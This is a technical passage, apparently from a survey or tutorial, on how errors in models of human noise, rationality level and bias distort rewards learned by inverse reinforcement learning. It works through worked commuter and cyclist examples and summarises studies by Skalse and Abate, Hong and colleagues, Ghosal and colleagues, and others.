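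In general, even a small error in the noise model can make the learned reward very wrong. Skalse and Abate consider people whose policy always stays within some small distance of the model's prediction. They prove that for any continuous behavioural model, however small that distance, the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards can come arbitrarily close to 1. Their examples use rewards close to zero. Someone who picks A over B 50.1% of the time slightly prefers A, but if a small quirk lowers this to 49.9%, the learner concludes that she prefers B. Sampling error has the same effect, since it would take about a million choices to be confident that 50.1% is more than half. Skalse and Abate consider rewards this close to zero unlikely and suggest setting a minimum size. That would rule out these examples, but a minimum is hard to justify for a very erratic person, who may choose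 almost evenly between options that matter to her a great deal.

A wrong discount factor causes trouble with much larger rewards. Take the cyclist as she was in the previous section, staying on the hill 80% of the time and in the valley 50%. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.95. The rewards that fit her behaviour are then

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.95 E[v(s′)]

for any function v. If somebody later plans with the correct discount factor, it helps to write the same reward as

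r(s,a) = { ln π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.9 E[v(s′)] } − 0.05 E[v(s′)]

The part in braces is a correct reward. The last term is an artefact that lowers the cyclist's reward when she wakes up where v is high. If v is 10 units higher on the hill than in the valley, each morning on the hill lowers her reward by an extra 0.5 units. Under every correct reward, her best choice is to ride up from the valley, but under this one it is to stay in the valley for good.

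The advice reverses when v is higher on the hill by more than 0.423 divided by the error in the discount factor. That is about 8.5 units for an error of 0.05, 42 for 0.01 and 423 for 0.001. However small the error, some reward fits the data perfectly and gives the wrong advice. Skalse and Abate prove this for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, in any environment where actions affect the next state. No error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee that the STARC distance stays below 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees between the two scaled rewards.

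Wrong transition probabilities work the same way. Suppose jams occur on 10% of days but the learner believes they occur on 11%. The learner can then explain a driver's choices by a huge loss in every jam and a huge gain on every clear day, which cancel on average at 11% but not at 10%.

These theorems compare the true and learned rewards under the same discount factor and transition probabilities. A learner that makes the same mistake in fitting and in planning can do better. With Ramachandran and Amir's model, such a learner recommends the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state, whatever discount factor it assumes. This is correct in the original environment if the demonstrator takes the best action most often. The mistake does harm when someone corrects it after fitting the reward or uses the reward in a different environment.

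### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, such as the weights on time and danger. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true θ* and the learner's maximum-likelihood estimate θ̃. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the person's own choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. The divergence is zero when the two models agree.

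The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to that model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error of the learner's estimate is more than half the largest possible. The construction takes the assumed model and a reward far from the learner's estimate, then raises the probability density in a tiny interval around each recorded action, for that reward only. If a driver turned the wheel by 3.127 degrees, for example, the density rises sharply at angles very close to 3.127. This makes the recorded actions the most likely ones under the distant reward, but the intervals are so narrow that the two models barely differ.

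Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely in practice. The construction requires her deviations from the assumed noise model to match the recorded demonstrations exactly, and she would hardly ever produce those demonstrations because the intervals contain so little total probability.

Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. If the true and the assumed model both meet this condition, then on average over records

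E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

where D is the divergence between the two models for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. With plenty of data the reason is easy to see. The estimate θ̃ is the value that fits best, and the curvature means that any other value, including the true one, must fit worse by at least c/2 times its squared distance from θ̃. But the true value can't fit worse than the best one by more than D. So if D is small, θ̃ has to be close to θ*.

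The constant c matters as much as D, so a closer noise model doesn't guarantee a better estimate when the person hardly ever errs. In the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better option. Suppose the commuter's noise is really normal and she avoids the junction 95% of the time. A learner who assumes logistic noise estimates a value of 2.94 instead of 1.64. D is 0.060 and c is 0.0475, so the bound on the squared error is 2.5, and the actual squared error is 1.7. If she avoids the junction 99.9% of the time, the two models are closer, with D = 0.040, but the learner estimates 6.91 instead of 3.09. The squared error is then 14.6, and the bound rises to 79 because c has fallen to 0.001.

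Strong log-concavity can also fail. It requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up from the middle is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The probability of going up falls and then rises again as θ grows, so its logarithm can't curve downwards throughout. This happens even though the person is close to optimal. Laplace noise fails the condition too, because the logarithm of the probability of the worse option falls in a straight line. Hong and colleagues think a weaker condition would probably give a similar bound.

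For a person who is too short-sighted, they also limit D itself:

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, γ̃ is the learner's discount factor, and γ* is the person's. A similar bound holds for someone with wrong beliefs about the transition probabilities. The bounds imply that the error goes to zero as the bias does, but they can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on D is 500.

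### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues test whether ordinary biases have the effect that the positive result predicts. In three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person tries to reach a goal worth 3 without falling into lava, but can settle for a waypoint worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner is given everything except the goal's value. It considers 64 candidate values between 1 and 4 and assumes that the person is noisily optimal.

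Hong and colleagues simulated a person who either overestimated her control over her movements or had too low a discount factor. An overconfident person heads for the goal when the waypoint would be wiser, and a short-sighted one settles for the waypoint too readily. As either bias increased, the error in the learned value grew with the divergence between the models, but less than proportionally. Small divergences led to small errors in all three gridworlds.

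The second task was Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 32 candidates, using 10,000 recorded actions at a time. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as in the gridworlds.

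Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the learner models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The error in the estimated pad position fell as the share of the human policy rose, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large one in the reward.

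This is encouraging evidence about real human errors, but it comes from an easy case. The learner had to estimate only one number, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had placed the pad themselves. Each model in the series was also a direct step towards the true policy. In practice, a researcher who improves a model of human behaviour may correct one bias but leave another that the first had been offsetting.

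### Why both conclusions can be true

Skalse and Abate ask whether an error in the model is safe for every possible reward. Hong and colleagues study the case where the reward has a known form and a limited size, and the data identify a single value of θ. The cyclist example shows why the size limit matters. For a discount factor that was wrong by 0.001 to reverse her advice, v had to be 423 units higher on the hill than in the valley. Such a v produces enormous rewards, and the bound on D includes the size of the largest reward. As the error in the discount factor shrinks, the rewards needed for bad advice grow at the same rate, so the product of the two stays roughly constant and the bound never rules those rewards out. If the learner knows that rewards are no larger than 10, a small enough error is safe for the cyclist.

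In the gridworlds, the form of the reward gives even more protection. Potential shaping would change the rewards of ordinary squares, but the learner takes those as known. It therefore has no free function v to absorb the effect of a wrong discount factor, so a small bias can only shift the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the set of possible rewards is restricted. They give the example of a reward that is zero except on a single transition. A wrong discount factor does no harm there because it doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

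The two teams also measure errors differently. If the commuter's noise is normal and the learner assumes logistic noise, the squared distance between the true and learned pairs of values is 1.99, but the STARC distance is only 0.016. Most of the squared distance comes from the difference in the unit of value. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using the squared distance, for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and for leaving open whether strong log-concavity usually holds, all of which Hong and colleagues list as limitations of their work.

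The optimistic result is therefore relevant when there are good grounds for restricting the reward, as in Lunar Lander. If the learner uses a large neural network because nobody knows what the person cares about, the pessimistic result is a better guide. Such a learner can still favour small or simple rewards, but this assumes that the person's real reward is small or simple too.

### Biases and missing options

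Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much harm large, ordinary biases do, which can't be learned from a bound for small errors or a worst case. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. They started from the equation that defines the value of each state and changed one part at a time. Lowering the discount factor made the simulated person short-sighted, and shifting the believed probabilities towards good outcomes made the person optimistic. Other changes produced people who overestimate their control over events, feel losses more strongly than gains, or judge an experience by its best moment.

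The learner updated its probabilities for the possible rewards by Bayes' rule. When it treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, the result could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, suppose there are two possible rewards, equally likely at first. The learner's model gives a person an 80% chance of picking the nearer option under the first reward and a 20% chance under the second. The person has the second reward, but she is so short-sighted that she picks the nearer option 80% of the time. After eight near choices and two far ones, the learner's odds are 4,096 to 1 in favor of the wrong reward, and more data will push them higher.

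Chan and colleagues found evidence that a learner assuming the right type of bias but the wrong severity still did better than one assuming noisy rationality. They also found that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones if the learner knows the bias exactly. They tested this in 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. For every type of bias except the one about losses and gains, the learner's conclusions were more accurate at some severity than they could be with a rational person. The best results from records of 30 steps came from optimists, people who thought outcomes were nearly random, and people with Boltzmann noise at β = 10.

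Chan and colleagues illustrate the reason with a driver who is about to merge. A rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, so an observer can infer her preference from what she does. In practice, the bias is hard to know, and a later section explains why demonstrations alone can't identify both the bias and the reward.

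The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. The commuter takes C rather than D 95% of the time, so a learner that assumes any symmetric noise distribution will infer that she prefers C. But suppose that, unknown to the learner, roadworks close D on 95% of mornings, and she takes D whenever it is open. Then she prefers D, even though the record is the same. In 2020, Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error, called choice set misspecification, and according to Skalse and Abate, they found it catastrophic in some cases. Knowing which mornings D was open would correct the error in the commuter's case, but a better noise distribution would not.

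## What if the amount of noise is unknown or differs between people and situations?

A learner may know which options a person had and the shape of her error distribution, but not how often she errs. In the Boltzmann model, a single number, β, sets the amount of noise, and many learners set it to 1. This guess is harmless for some uses of the learned reward, but it can reverse the conclusion in others, such as combining several kinds of evidence or learning from several people at once.

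### Careful people and strong preferences

The commuter picks A, which saves ten minutes, over B 80% of the time. Under logistic noise this means that

β × (v(A) − v(B)) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386

If β is 1, the ten minutes are worth 1.386 units to her. If β is 10, they are worth 0.139 units, and if β is 0.1, they are worth 13.86. All three pairs predict 80%, so a careful person with weak preferences produces the same record as a careless person with strong ones. Observing whole sequences of choices doesn't help, because multiplying every step's reward by ten multiplies every Q-value by ten, and dividing β by ten cancels the change.

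A navigation system that only has to choose routes for this commuter can ignore the problem, because Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β does not change how the learned cost function ranks all policies. The system can also predict how often she will make mistakes on a new road, if she is as careful there as before.

The unit matters when the learner compares her reward with something measured in another unit. Suppose she shares a car with a colleague. When driving alone, she takes the quick road 95% of the time and he takes the quiet road 80% of the time. With β = 1 for both, the quick road is worth 2.94 units to her and the quiet road 1.39 units to him, so the quick road is better for the two of them together. But if she is three times as careful as he is (β = 3 for her and 1 for him), her preference is worth only 0.98 units, and the quiet road is better. Watching more of their solo trips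 would not show the learner which values of β are right.

An obvious remedy is to normalise, for example by requiring the vector of reward weights to have length 1. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed show what this contributes in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025). They study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each player follows the Boltzmann model, given how the other plays. Taking logarithms turns the players' behaviour into linear equations:

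X θ = τ y

θ holds the reward weights, and τ = 1/β is the amount of noise. The vector y lists the log-odds of each action against a reference action, and X lists the matching differences in average features. If θ and τ satisfy the equations, so do 5θ and 5τ. Virk and colleagues prove that, once the length of θ is known, θ and τ are both identifiable exactly when the columns of X are linearly independent and y is not zero. If y is zero, both players choose evenly among all their actions, which could mean that they are indifferent or that they are choosing at random.

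Their method first estimates θ/τ by least squares, then divides the length of θ, which it assumes is known, by the length of that estimate to get τ. If the assumed length is five times too large, so is τ, but the direction of θ is unaffected. In a simulation where the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true length to ten times the true length, the error in the direction stayed low. The data therefore determine the features' relative weights, but the scale on which the method reports the players' rationality depends on the assumed length.

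Such a β doesn't measure carefulness alone either, because it also depends on the units. The commuter's log-odds give weights of 0.139 per minute and 2.944 for the junction, so if the true weights have length 1, β is 2.9. Measuring time in hours makes the first weight 8.32 and β 8.8, though she hasn't changed. Normalising both passengers' weights would settle the argument in the car, but only by assuming that they care equally strongly overall, in whatever units the learner uses.

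An assistant that has to decide whether to interrupt someone with a question has the same problem. Suppose it is 70% sure which of two roads is ten minutes quicker. Guessing adds an average of 0.3 × 1.386/β units to the commuter's cost, which is 0.42 if β = 1 and 0.83 if β = 0.5. If the designer sets the cost of an interruption at 0.5 units, the assistant guesses when it assumes β = 1 and asks when it assumes β = 0.5. The designer can avoid this problem by stating the cost of an interruption in minutes, because guessing wastes three minutes on average whatever β is.

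### Demonstrations, answers and stop buttons

People also reveal what they want by answering questions or by switching a machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each kind of evidence as a noisy choice from a set of options. A learner can then multiply the likelihoods, but it needs a β for each kind of evidence. There is little reason to expect these βs to be equal, since driving a robot arm through a task is harder than saying which of two recorded movements looks better.

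Suppose the commuter prefers the quick road to the quiet one by 1 unit, and the learner considers only this reward and its opposite. She is new in town, so she chooses roads erratically (β = 0.4) but answers questions reliably (β = 3). In ten drives she takes the quick road only four times. The probability of her taking it four times or fewer is about one in six. She then says that she prefers the quick road.

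Each drive changes the odds between the two rewards by a factor of exp(0.4), towards one or the other. Six quiet drives and four quick ones therefore favour the wrong reward by exp(0.8), or 2.2 to 1. Her answer favours the right reward by exp(3), or 20 to 1. A learner given both βs therefore ends at 9 to 1 in favour of the right reward. A learner that uses β = 1 for everything ends at 2.7 to 1 against it, because it gives the drives too much weight and the answer too little.

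Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much this matters. Their simulated people moved around a grid of 100 coloured squares, and the learner had to infer the reward for each of four colours. It received demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or emergency stops, where a person watches the robot's planned path and chooses where it should stop. The learner either assumed β = 1, knew the true β, or estimated β in a calibration phase. In that phase, the researchers gave the person a known reward to pursue, so that β was the only unknown, and fitted β by maximum likelihood. They used four such rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each.

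When the feedback was very noisy, learners that assumed β = 1 did much worse than the others, while calibration worked almost as well as knowing β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. A high β makes the learner confident after little evidence. If the person picks an option that is worse by d, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βd), so when β is high, one clear mistake can nearly rule out the true reward.

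Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low guess is safe with a perfect decision-maker, but they wrongly claim that the true reward is then always a maximum-likelihood estimate at every β. If she correctly picks an option that is better by 1 unit, a reward that makes it better by 2 units fits the choice more closely at every β above zero. The case for guessing low therefore depends on the danger of overconfidence and on the simulations, in which a low guess made the estimated reward values less accurate but led to behaviour that was about as good.

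Calibration also helped with some simulated people who don't follow the Boltzmann model at any β. When they were both short-sighted and inclined to judge an experience by its best moment, the learner that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. The calibrated learner lost 11%, and one that was given the exact biases lost 5%. Calibration didn't help with optimists. The best-fitting β varied little between rewards for short-sighted people, so a value fitted to one reward suited others, but it varied a great deal for optimists.

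A learner that can choose what to ask also needs β to make that choice. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when β was high. A person giving a demonstration chooses among all possible paths, many of which reveal little about the reward, and an erratic person often picks one of those. A well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both revealing. When comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations (β = 10 against 0.1), using the correct βs to choose the questions made a large difference. The advice to guess low therefore applies to interpreting feedback, since a learner that underestimates how well people answer questions may fail to ask them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which an expert should demonstrate.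 It also assumes a known β, and reports that a wrong one adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested calibration with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls were slippery, which made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β on four of the rewards helped the learner infer the fifth more accurately from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner chose what to ask for.

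The study is small, and its participants pursued rewards that the researchers had assigned. Using calibration to learn someone's own preferences requires her to be as careful with her own aims as with an assigned one, and it requires knowing how large her own reward is relative to the assigned one. A driver may take more care with her children in the car than in a simulator, and the learner would then wrongly infer a stronger preference from the extra care.

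### People who differ in skill

Suppose a second commuter shares the first one's reward but picks A only 60% of the time. Under logistic noise, the ratio of their βs is ln(0.8/0.2) / ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.386/0.405 = 3.42. The unit of value cancels, so if two people share a reward, the data identify how much more careful one is than the other. The ratio still depends on the shape of the noise, and would be 3.32 under normal noise and 4.11 under Laplace noise.

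We can test the assumption that the two commuters share a reward by observing another choice. The first commuter picks C, which avoids the junction, 95% of the time. If the second has the same reward and a β smaller by a factor of 3.42, she should pick C 70% of the time. If she picks it 90% of the time, then they want different things, her carefulness varies, or the noise isn't logistic. This test is poor at distinguishing between noise distributions, because the expected figure would be 69% with normal noise and 71% with Laplace noise.

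Ignoring the difference between the two commuters distorts even the cost ratios that a wrong β would leave intact. When equal numbers of their choices are pooled, A is chosen 70% of the time and C 83% of the time. Fitting a single β to these choices makes avoiding the junction worth 1.84 times as much as saving ten minutes, when the true ratio is 2.12 for both commuters. The learner would then save them twenty minutes rather than avoid the junction, though both would prefer to avoid it. The average of two logistic curves with different slopes isn't a logistic curve, so no single β describes the pooled choices.

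People may also differ in what they think is good. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe each demonstrator i by two quantities. A precision β_i sets the noise in her choices, and a deviation ε_i distorts the reward she pursues:

r_i(s,a) = (θ + ε_i) · f(s,a)

The vector f lists the features, θ holds the true weights, and the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model for r_i with inverse temperature β_i. A demonstrator with a small ε_i is accurate. The method, IRLEED, looks for the θ, ε_i and β_i that make all the records most likely. At each step it computes the gap between a demonstrator's average feature totals and the totals the current model predicts for her. It moves ε_i in the direction of her own gap, and θ in the direction of the β_i-weighted sum of everyone's gaps. It lowers β_i if the model predicts more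 of her perceived reward than she obtained, and raises it if the model predicts less.

Different combinations of θ and deviations can fit the records equally well. Suppose one driver acts as if the junction were worth three times the ten minutes, and another as if it were worth the same as the ten minutes. The true θ may be 2 with errors of +1 and −1, 3 with errors of 0 and −2, or 0 with errors of +3 and +1. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but that other values do too. In practice, they add a penalty on the squared size of the deviations. In this example, the penalty selects the average, 2, which is correct if the drivers' errors cancel out. If both drivers exaggerate the danger, the estimate is too high.

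The penalty doesn't fix the unit either. Dividing every reward by ten and multiplying every β_i by ten leaves the fit unchanged and makes the penalty smaller, so the learner still has to normalise.

Beliaev and Pedarsani compared IRLEED with the ordinary maximum-entropy method in a gridworld with five simulated demonstrators. The ordinary method can do no better than the demonstrators' average, because it matches their average feature totals. Over 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average, with the largest gains when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate. The simulation suited IRLEED, though, because the researchers drew the demonstrators' deviations from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the errors tended to cancel.

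They also tested IRLEED on Lunar Lander with three simulated players whose accuracy and precision were both low. IRLEED's policy scored 1.28 times as much as the best player, while the policy from IQ, the existing method it builds on, scored 0.68 times as much. The two methods performed about equally on good demonstrations.

The evidence with real people comes from two Atari games. Adding recordings of skilled human players to those of a trained program raised IRLEED's score in *Space Invaders* from 768 to 910, while IQ's stayed at about 755. In *Qbert*, IRLEED's score rose from 8,049 to 9,336, and IQ's only from 8,092 to 8,182. But the human recordings had different colours and timing from the simulated game, and every method did badly when it learned from them alone. The results show that IRLEED can get some use out of a poorly matched source, but not that it correctly models how people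 err. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the learned reward only in the gridworld, and they give no guarantee that it is closer to the true reward than the ordinary method's.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the Boltzmann model and treat skill as a mixing proportion. Each recorded pair of a state and an action comes either from an optimal policy or from a worse one, and everybody shares the same two policies. A demonstrator with skill α_i produces a pair x with probability

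α_i p(x) + (1 − α_i) q(x)

where p and q are the frequencies of x under the optimal and the worse policy. The noise can have any shape, because q is unrestricted, but everyone has to make the same kinds of mistakes.

Suppose two demonstrators have skills of 0.8 and 0.3. A pair that only the optimal policy produces appears 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 times as often in the first demonstrator's data as in the second's, and a pair that only the worse policy produces appears 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 times as often. If both kinds of pair exist, these are the most extreme ratios in the data, and the learner can solve the two equations for the two skills. Pan and colleagues call such pairs anchor points and assume the data contain them. The method also works only if the demonstrators differ in skill, since otherwise every ratio is 1.

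A second solution, with skills of 0.2 and 0.7, swaps the roles of the two policies. Frequencies alone can't show which of two behaviours is the good one, so the researchers ask an expert to check a few pairs. They used five pairs in their main experiments and found that one pair worked about as well.

The algorithm starts from random guesses of the skills and trains a classifier to predict who produced each pair. It uses these predictions to compute the probability that each pair is optimal. It then re-estimates each person's skill as the share of their pairs with a probability above one half, and repeats. If the estimated skills come out nearly equal, it starts again from new guesses. Finally, it trains a policy in simulation with a reward based on the probabilities, and corrects the probabilities during training.

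Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, with six demonstrators created by mixing the output of a fully trained program and a partly trained one. With skills between 0.1 and 0.9, the estimated skills had errors below 0.004, and on a four-legged robot the final policy scored 6,085, against 1,744 for the best rival method that also used all the data. With skills between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors were between 0.03 and 0.13, as large as the skills themselves on some tasks. At first, only 43% to 79% of the pairs that the method labelled optimal were optimal. Later training raised this to between 88% and 99.9%, but for that stage the researchers had set the share of pairs to treat as optimal to its true average, which requires knowing something about the amount of noise.

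The method is also designed to recover less about the objective than the others. Its reward rises with the probability that an action came from the optimal policy and does not depend on how bad a mistake is. The learner can use it to choose which actions to copy, but not to work out how many minutes the junction is worth.

### Carefulness that changes with the situation

The same person may be alert at the junction and distracted on an empty road. The ten minutes are worth 1.386/β₁ and avoiding the junction is worth 2.944/β₂. If β can take any value in each state, the ratio between them can be any positive number, so the learner cannot compare them. Within one state, the learner can still infer which option is better. With three options, it can also infer the ratio of the gap between the best and second-best to the gap between the second-best and worst.

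| What may vary | What unlimited choices identify under logistic noise |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one unknown β) | All differences in value, in one unknown unit |
| β between people who share a reward | The same, and the ratios between their βs |
| β and the reward between people | Each person's differences in value, in her own unknown unit |
| β between states | The order of the options in each state, and the ratios of the gaps between them if there are at least three |

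In sequences of choices, Cao and colleagues found one free number per state. If β is also unknown and can differ between states, each state has a second free number. The cyclist has two actions in each of two places, so there are four free numbers for her four unknown rewards. Her choices can then rule out some combinations of rewards, but they no longer establish any equation between the rewards.

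Restricting how β varies can make the comparison possible again. The simplest restriction is to assume that each person has one β for all states. If that assumption is too strong, the learner can sort the states into groups, such as calm and hurried mornings, give each group its own β, and look for a choice that the person faces in both. If she picks the better option 80% of the time when calm and 60% when hurried, her β is 3.42 times higher on calm mornings. The learner can use this ratio to express the cost differences it infers from her other hurried choices in the same unit as those from calm mornings. This requires the cost difference between the two options to be the same in both groups. A and B don't meet this condition, because minutes probably matter more to her when she is late.

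A second person can play the same role. If someone with the same reward is equally careful in every state, the learner can infer the relative values from her choices, then use them to work out the first person's β in each state. The learner can also use a known quantity that is present in every choice. If each state offers two options that differ only by ten minutes, the learner can express every other difference in value in that state in minutes, because β cancels.

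In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, Zheng, Liu and Ni instead assume that nearly all actions are reliable and a few are badly wrong. They start from Ramachandran and Amir's model and replace β with a separate reliability α, between 0 and 1, for each recorded action. Suppose a driver takes a road that is 5 units worse than the only alternative. With α = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.7%, so the learner would change the reward a good deal to explain it. With α = 0.1, the probability is 38%, and the choice has little influence on the reward.

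If the reliability α of each action were unconstrained, the learner could dismiss any action as unreliable. Zheng and colleagues therefore write α = exp(−g²) and give g a Laplace prior. The prior's sharp peak at g = 0 pulls most reliabilities to 1, which also fixes the scale of the reward, while its long tails allow a few reliabilities to fall close to 0. The algorithm alternates between estimating each action's reliability under the current reward and re-estimating the reward with each action weighted by its reliability.

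In simulated gridworlds, 10% of the trajectories were unreliable, with an average α of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the rest. Each trajectory had a single α. The method recovered the reward more accurately than Ramachandran and Amir's original method and was better at identifying the unreliable trajectories. It also performed better than a version with a normal prior, whose thin tails prevented that version from completely discounting the worst trajectories.

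They then applied it to more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. About 10% of the training trips were by empty taxis or by drivers plainly taking detours. Nobody knows the true cost of each road, so they checked how well the learned reward predicted new trips with passengers. For most of these trips, the average probability it gave to the driver's actual turns was about 96%, clearly higher than with the two other methods.

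The driver of an empty taxi is looking for passengers, which is a different objective, not a mistake. The method discounts the trip because it is unusual, and it would discount a rare but genuine preference for the same reason. For example, if drivers avoid a certain bridge only when it is icy, and the record doesn't include the weather, those few trips look like noise. A bad habit that most drivers share, however, becomes part of the learned reward.

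### When no reward explains the person

A low estimate of β can also mean that the learner's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose it assumes that only time can matter to the commuter, but she always takes the prettier road, which is quicker on half of her trips. No weight on time predicts her choices, so the best-fitting β is zero. The model then treats her choices as completely random, even though she always takes the road she prefers.

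Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this as a warning signal in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A person guides a robot arm to show it how to move cups from a shelf to a table. The robot considers how efficient the movement is, how close the cup stays to the table, and whether it passes near a laptop. It assumes the maximum-entropy model, with a cost equal to β times a weighted sum of these three features, and θ lists the weights. The robot starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of θ and β on a grid, and updates them by Bayes' rule after each demonstration. Every θ has length 1, because otherwise larger weights could offset a low β, which would then reveal nothing about the fit. The sum over all possible trajectories is too large to compute, so Bobu and colleagues replace it with 1,500 trajectories,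 each optimal for some random θ. They say this shortcut works well but has no theoretical justification.

Three demonstrations illustrate the method. The robot inferred the right weights and the highest β on the grid from a computed trajectory that kept the cup as close to the table as possible. When a real person demonstrated the same preference, the robot still favoured the right weights, but with a lower β and less certainty. The last trajectory was optimal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the three features. The robot then assigned almost equal probability to all the weights, and most of the probability was on the lowest values of β.

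The right response to a low β depends on the task. If β is low for every θ, a robot working with someone can stop and ask what she meant, and a robot that she is pushing off its planned path can ignore the push and carry on. A robot can also keep planning with its updated probabilities. At β = 0, every θ predicts the demonstration equally well, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the weights. A robot with β fixed at a high value would have picked whichever of its three features happened to fit best.

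But β measures only how well the best available reward fits, so clumsiness and a missing feature both lower it. The robot can reasonably disregard a person's pushes if she is clumsy, but not if she is trying to keep a cup of hot coffee away from her face. Conversely, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may explain a demonstration quite well with the features it has, even though the person cared about something else, and that this becomes more likely as the set of possible rewards grows. They suggest collecting more varied demonstrations, since each may fit some reward while no single reward fits them all. Repeating the same task would help to separate clumsiness from a missing feature, because a clumsy person's movements scatter in different directions, while someone keeping the cup away from her face bends the path the same way every time.

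## Can single choices reveal the objective when the shape of the noise is unknown?

Most of the methods in the previous section let the amount of noise vary but kept the logistic curve. Since the 1970s, economists have worked on estimating preferences without assuming any curve, starting with one-off choices between two options. Instead they assume that the difference in value between the options is a weighted sum of known features. The person takes the first option when

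w·x + u > 0

where x lists how the first option differs from the second on each feature, w holds the weights, and u is a random error with an unknown distribution. A model like this is called semiparametric, because the reward has a fixed form with a few unknown numbers while the noise distribution is free. For the commuter, x has two entries: the time that the first route saves, in tens of minutes, and the number of dangerous junctions it avoids. Call their weights w_T and w_J. The first section left open whether she would rather save twenty minutes or avoid the junction, which depends on whether w_J is more than twice w_T.

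The learner still has to assume something about u, because if the errors could favour the worse option every time, the learner could infer nothing about her values from her choices. It can assume that u has median zero whatever the features are, so the error is as likely to favour one option as the other. Or it can assume that u is independent of the features, so its distribution can have any shape but is the same for every pair of options.

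### What a majority reveals

Suppose the errors have median zero and the first route is better, so w·x is positive. The commuter takes the first route whenever u is positive, which happens half the time, and also when u is negative but too small to outweigh w·x. She therefore takes the better route more than half the time. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, show that no other assumption about the noise is needed, so its size and shape may differ between pairs of routes. If they do, choosing one route 95% of the time doesn't imply a stronger preference than choosing another 80% of the time, just as when β varies between states.

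Skalse and Abate's condition for getting the optimal policies right was similar, since it required the best action to be the most frequent one. Their learned reward added nothing in the original environment, but learning the weights is useful here because weights learned from some pairs of routes predict which route is better in pairs the commuter has never faced.

Suppose she faces six kinds of choice, each often enough for the learner to know which option she usually takes. If we plot w_T horizontally and w_J vertically, her usual option in each kind of choice rules out all the weights on one side of a line through the origin. The unit of value is again unknown, so the learner can recover only the direction of the weights. The last column gives this direction as an angle from the horizontal axis.

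| Choice | What she usually takes | Implication | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 10 minutes or not, all else equal | The quicker route | w_T > 0 | −90° to 90° |
| Avoid the junction or not, all else equal | The safer route | w_J > 0 | 0° to 90° |
| Save 40 minutes or avoid the junction | The quicker route | w_J < 4w_T | 0° to 76.0° |
| Save 20 minutes or avoid the junction | The safer route | w_J > 2w_T | 63.4° to 76.0° |
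| Save 30 minutes or avoid the junction | The quicker route | w_J < 3w_T | 63.4° to 71.6° |
| Save 25 minutes or avoid the junction | The quicker route | w_J < 2.5w_T | 63.4° to 68.2° |

The first two rows are the choices between A and B and between C and D. On their own, these choices are consistent with every positive exchange rate between minutes and junctions.

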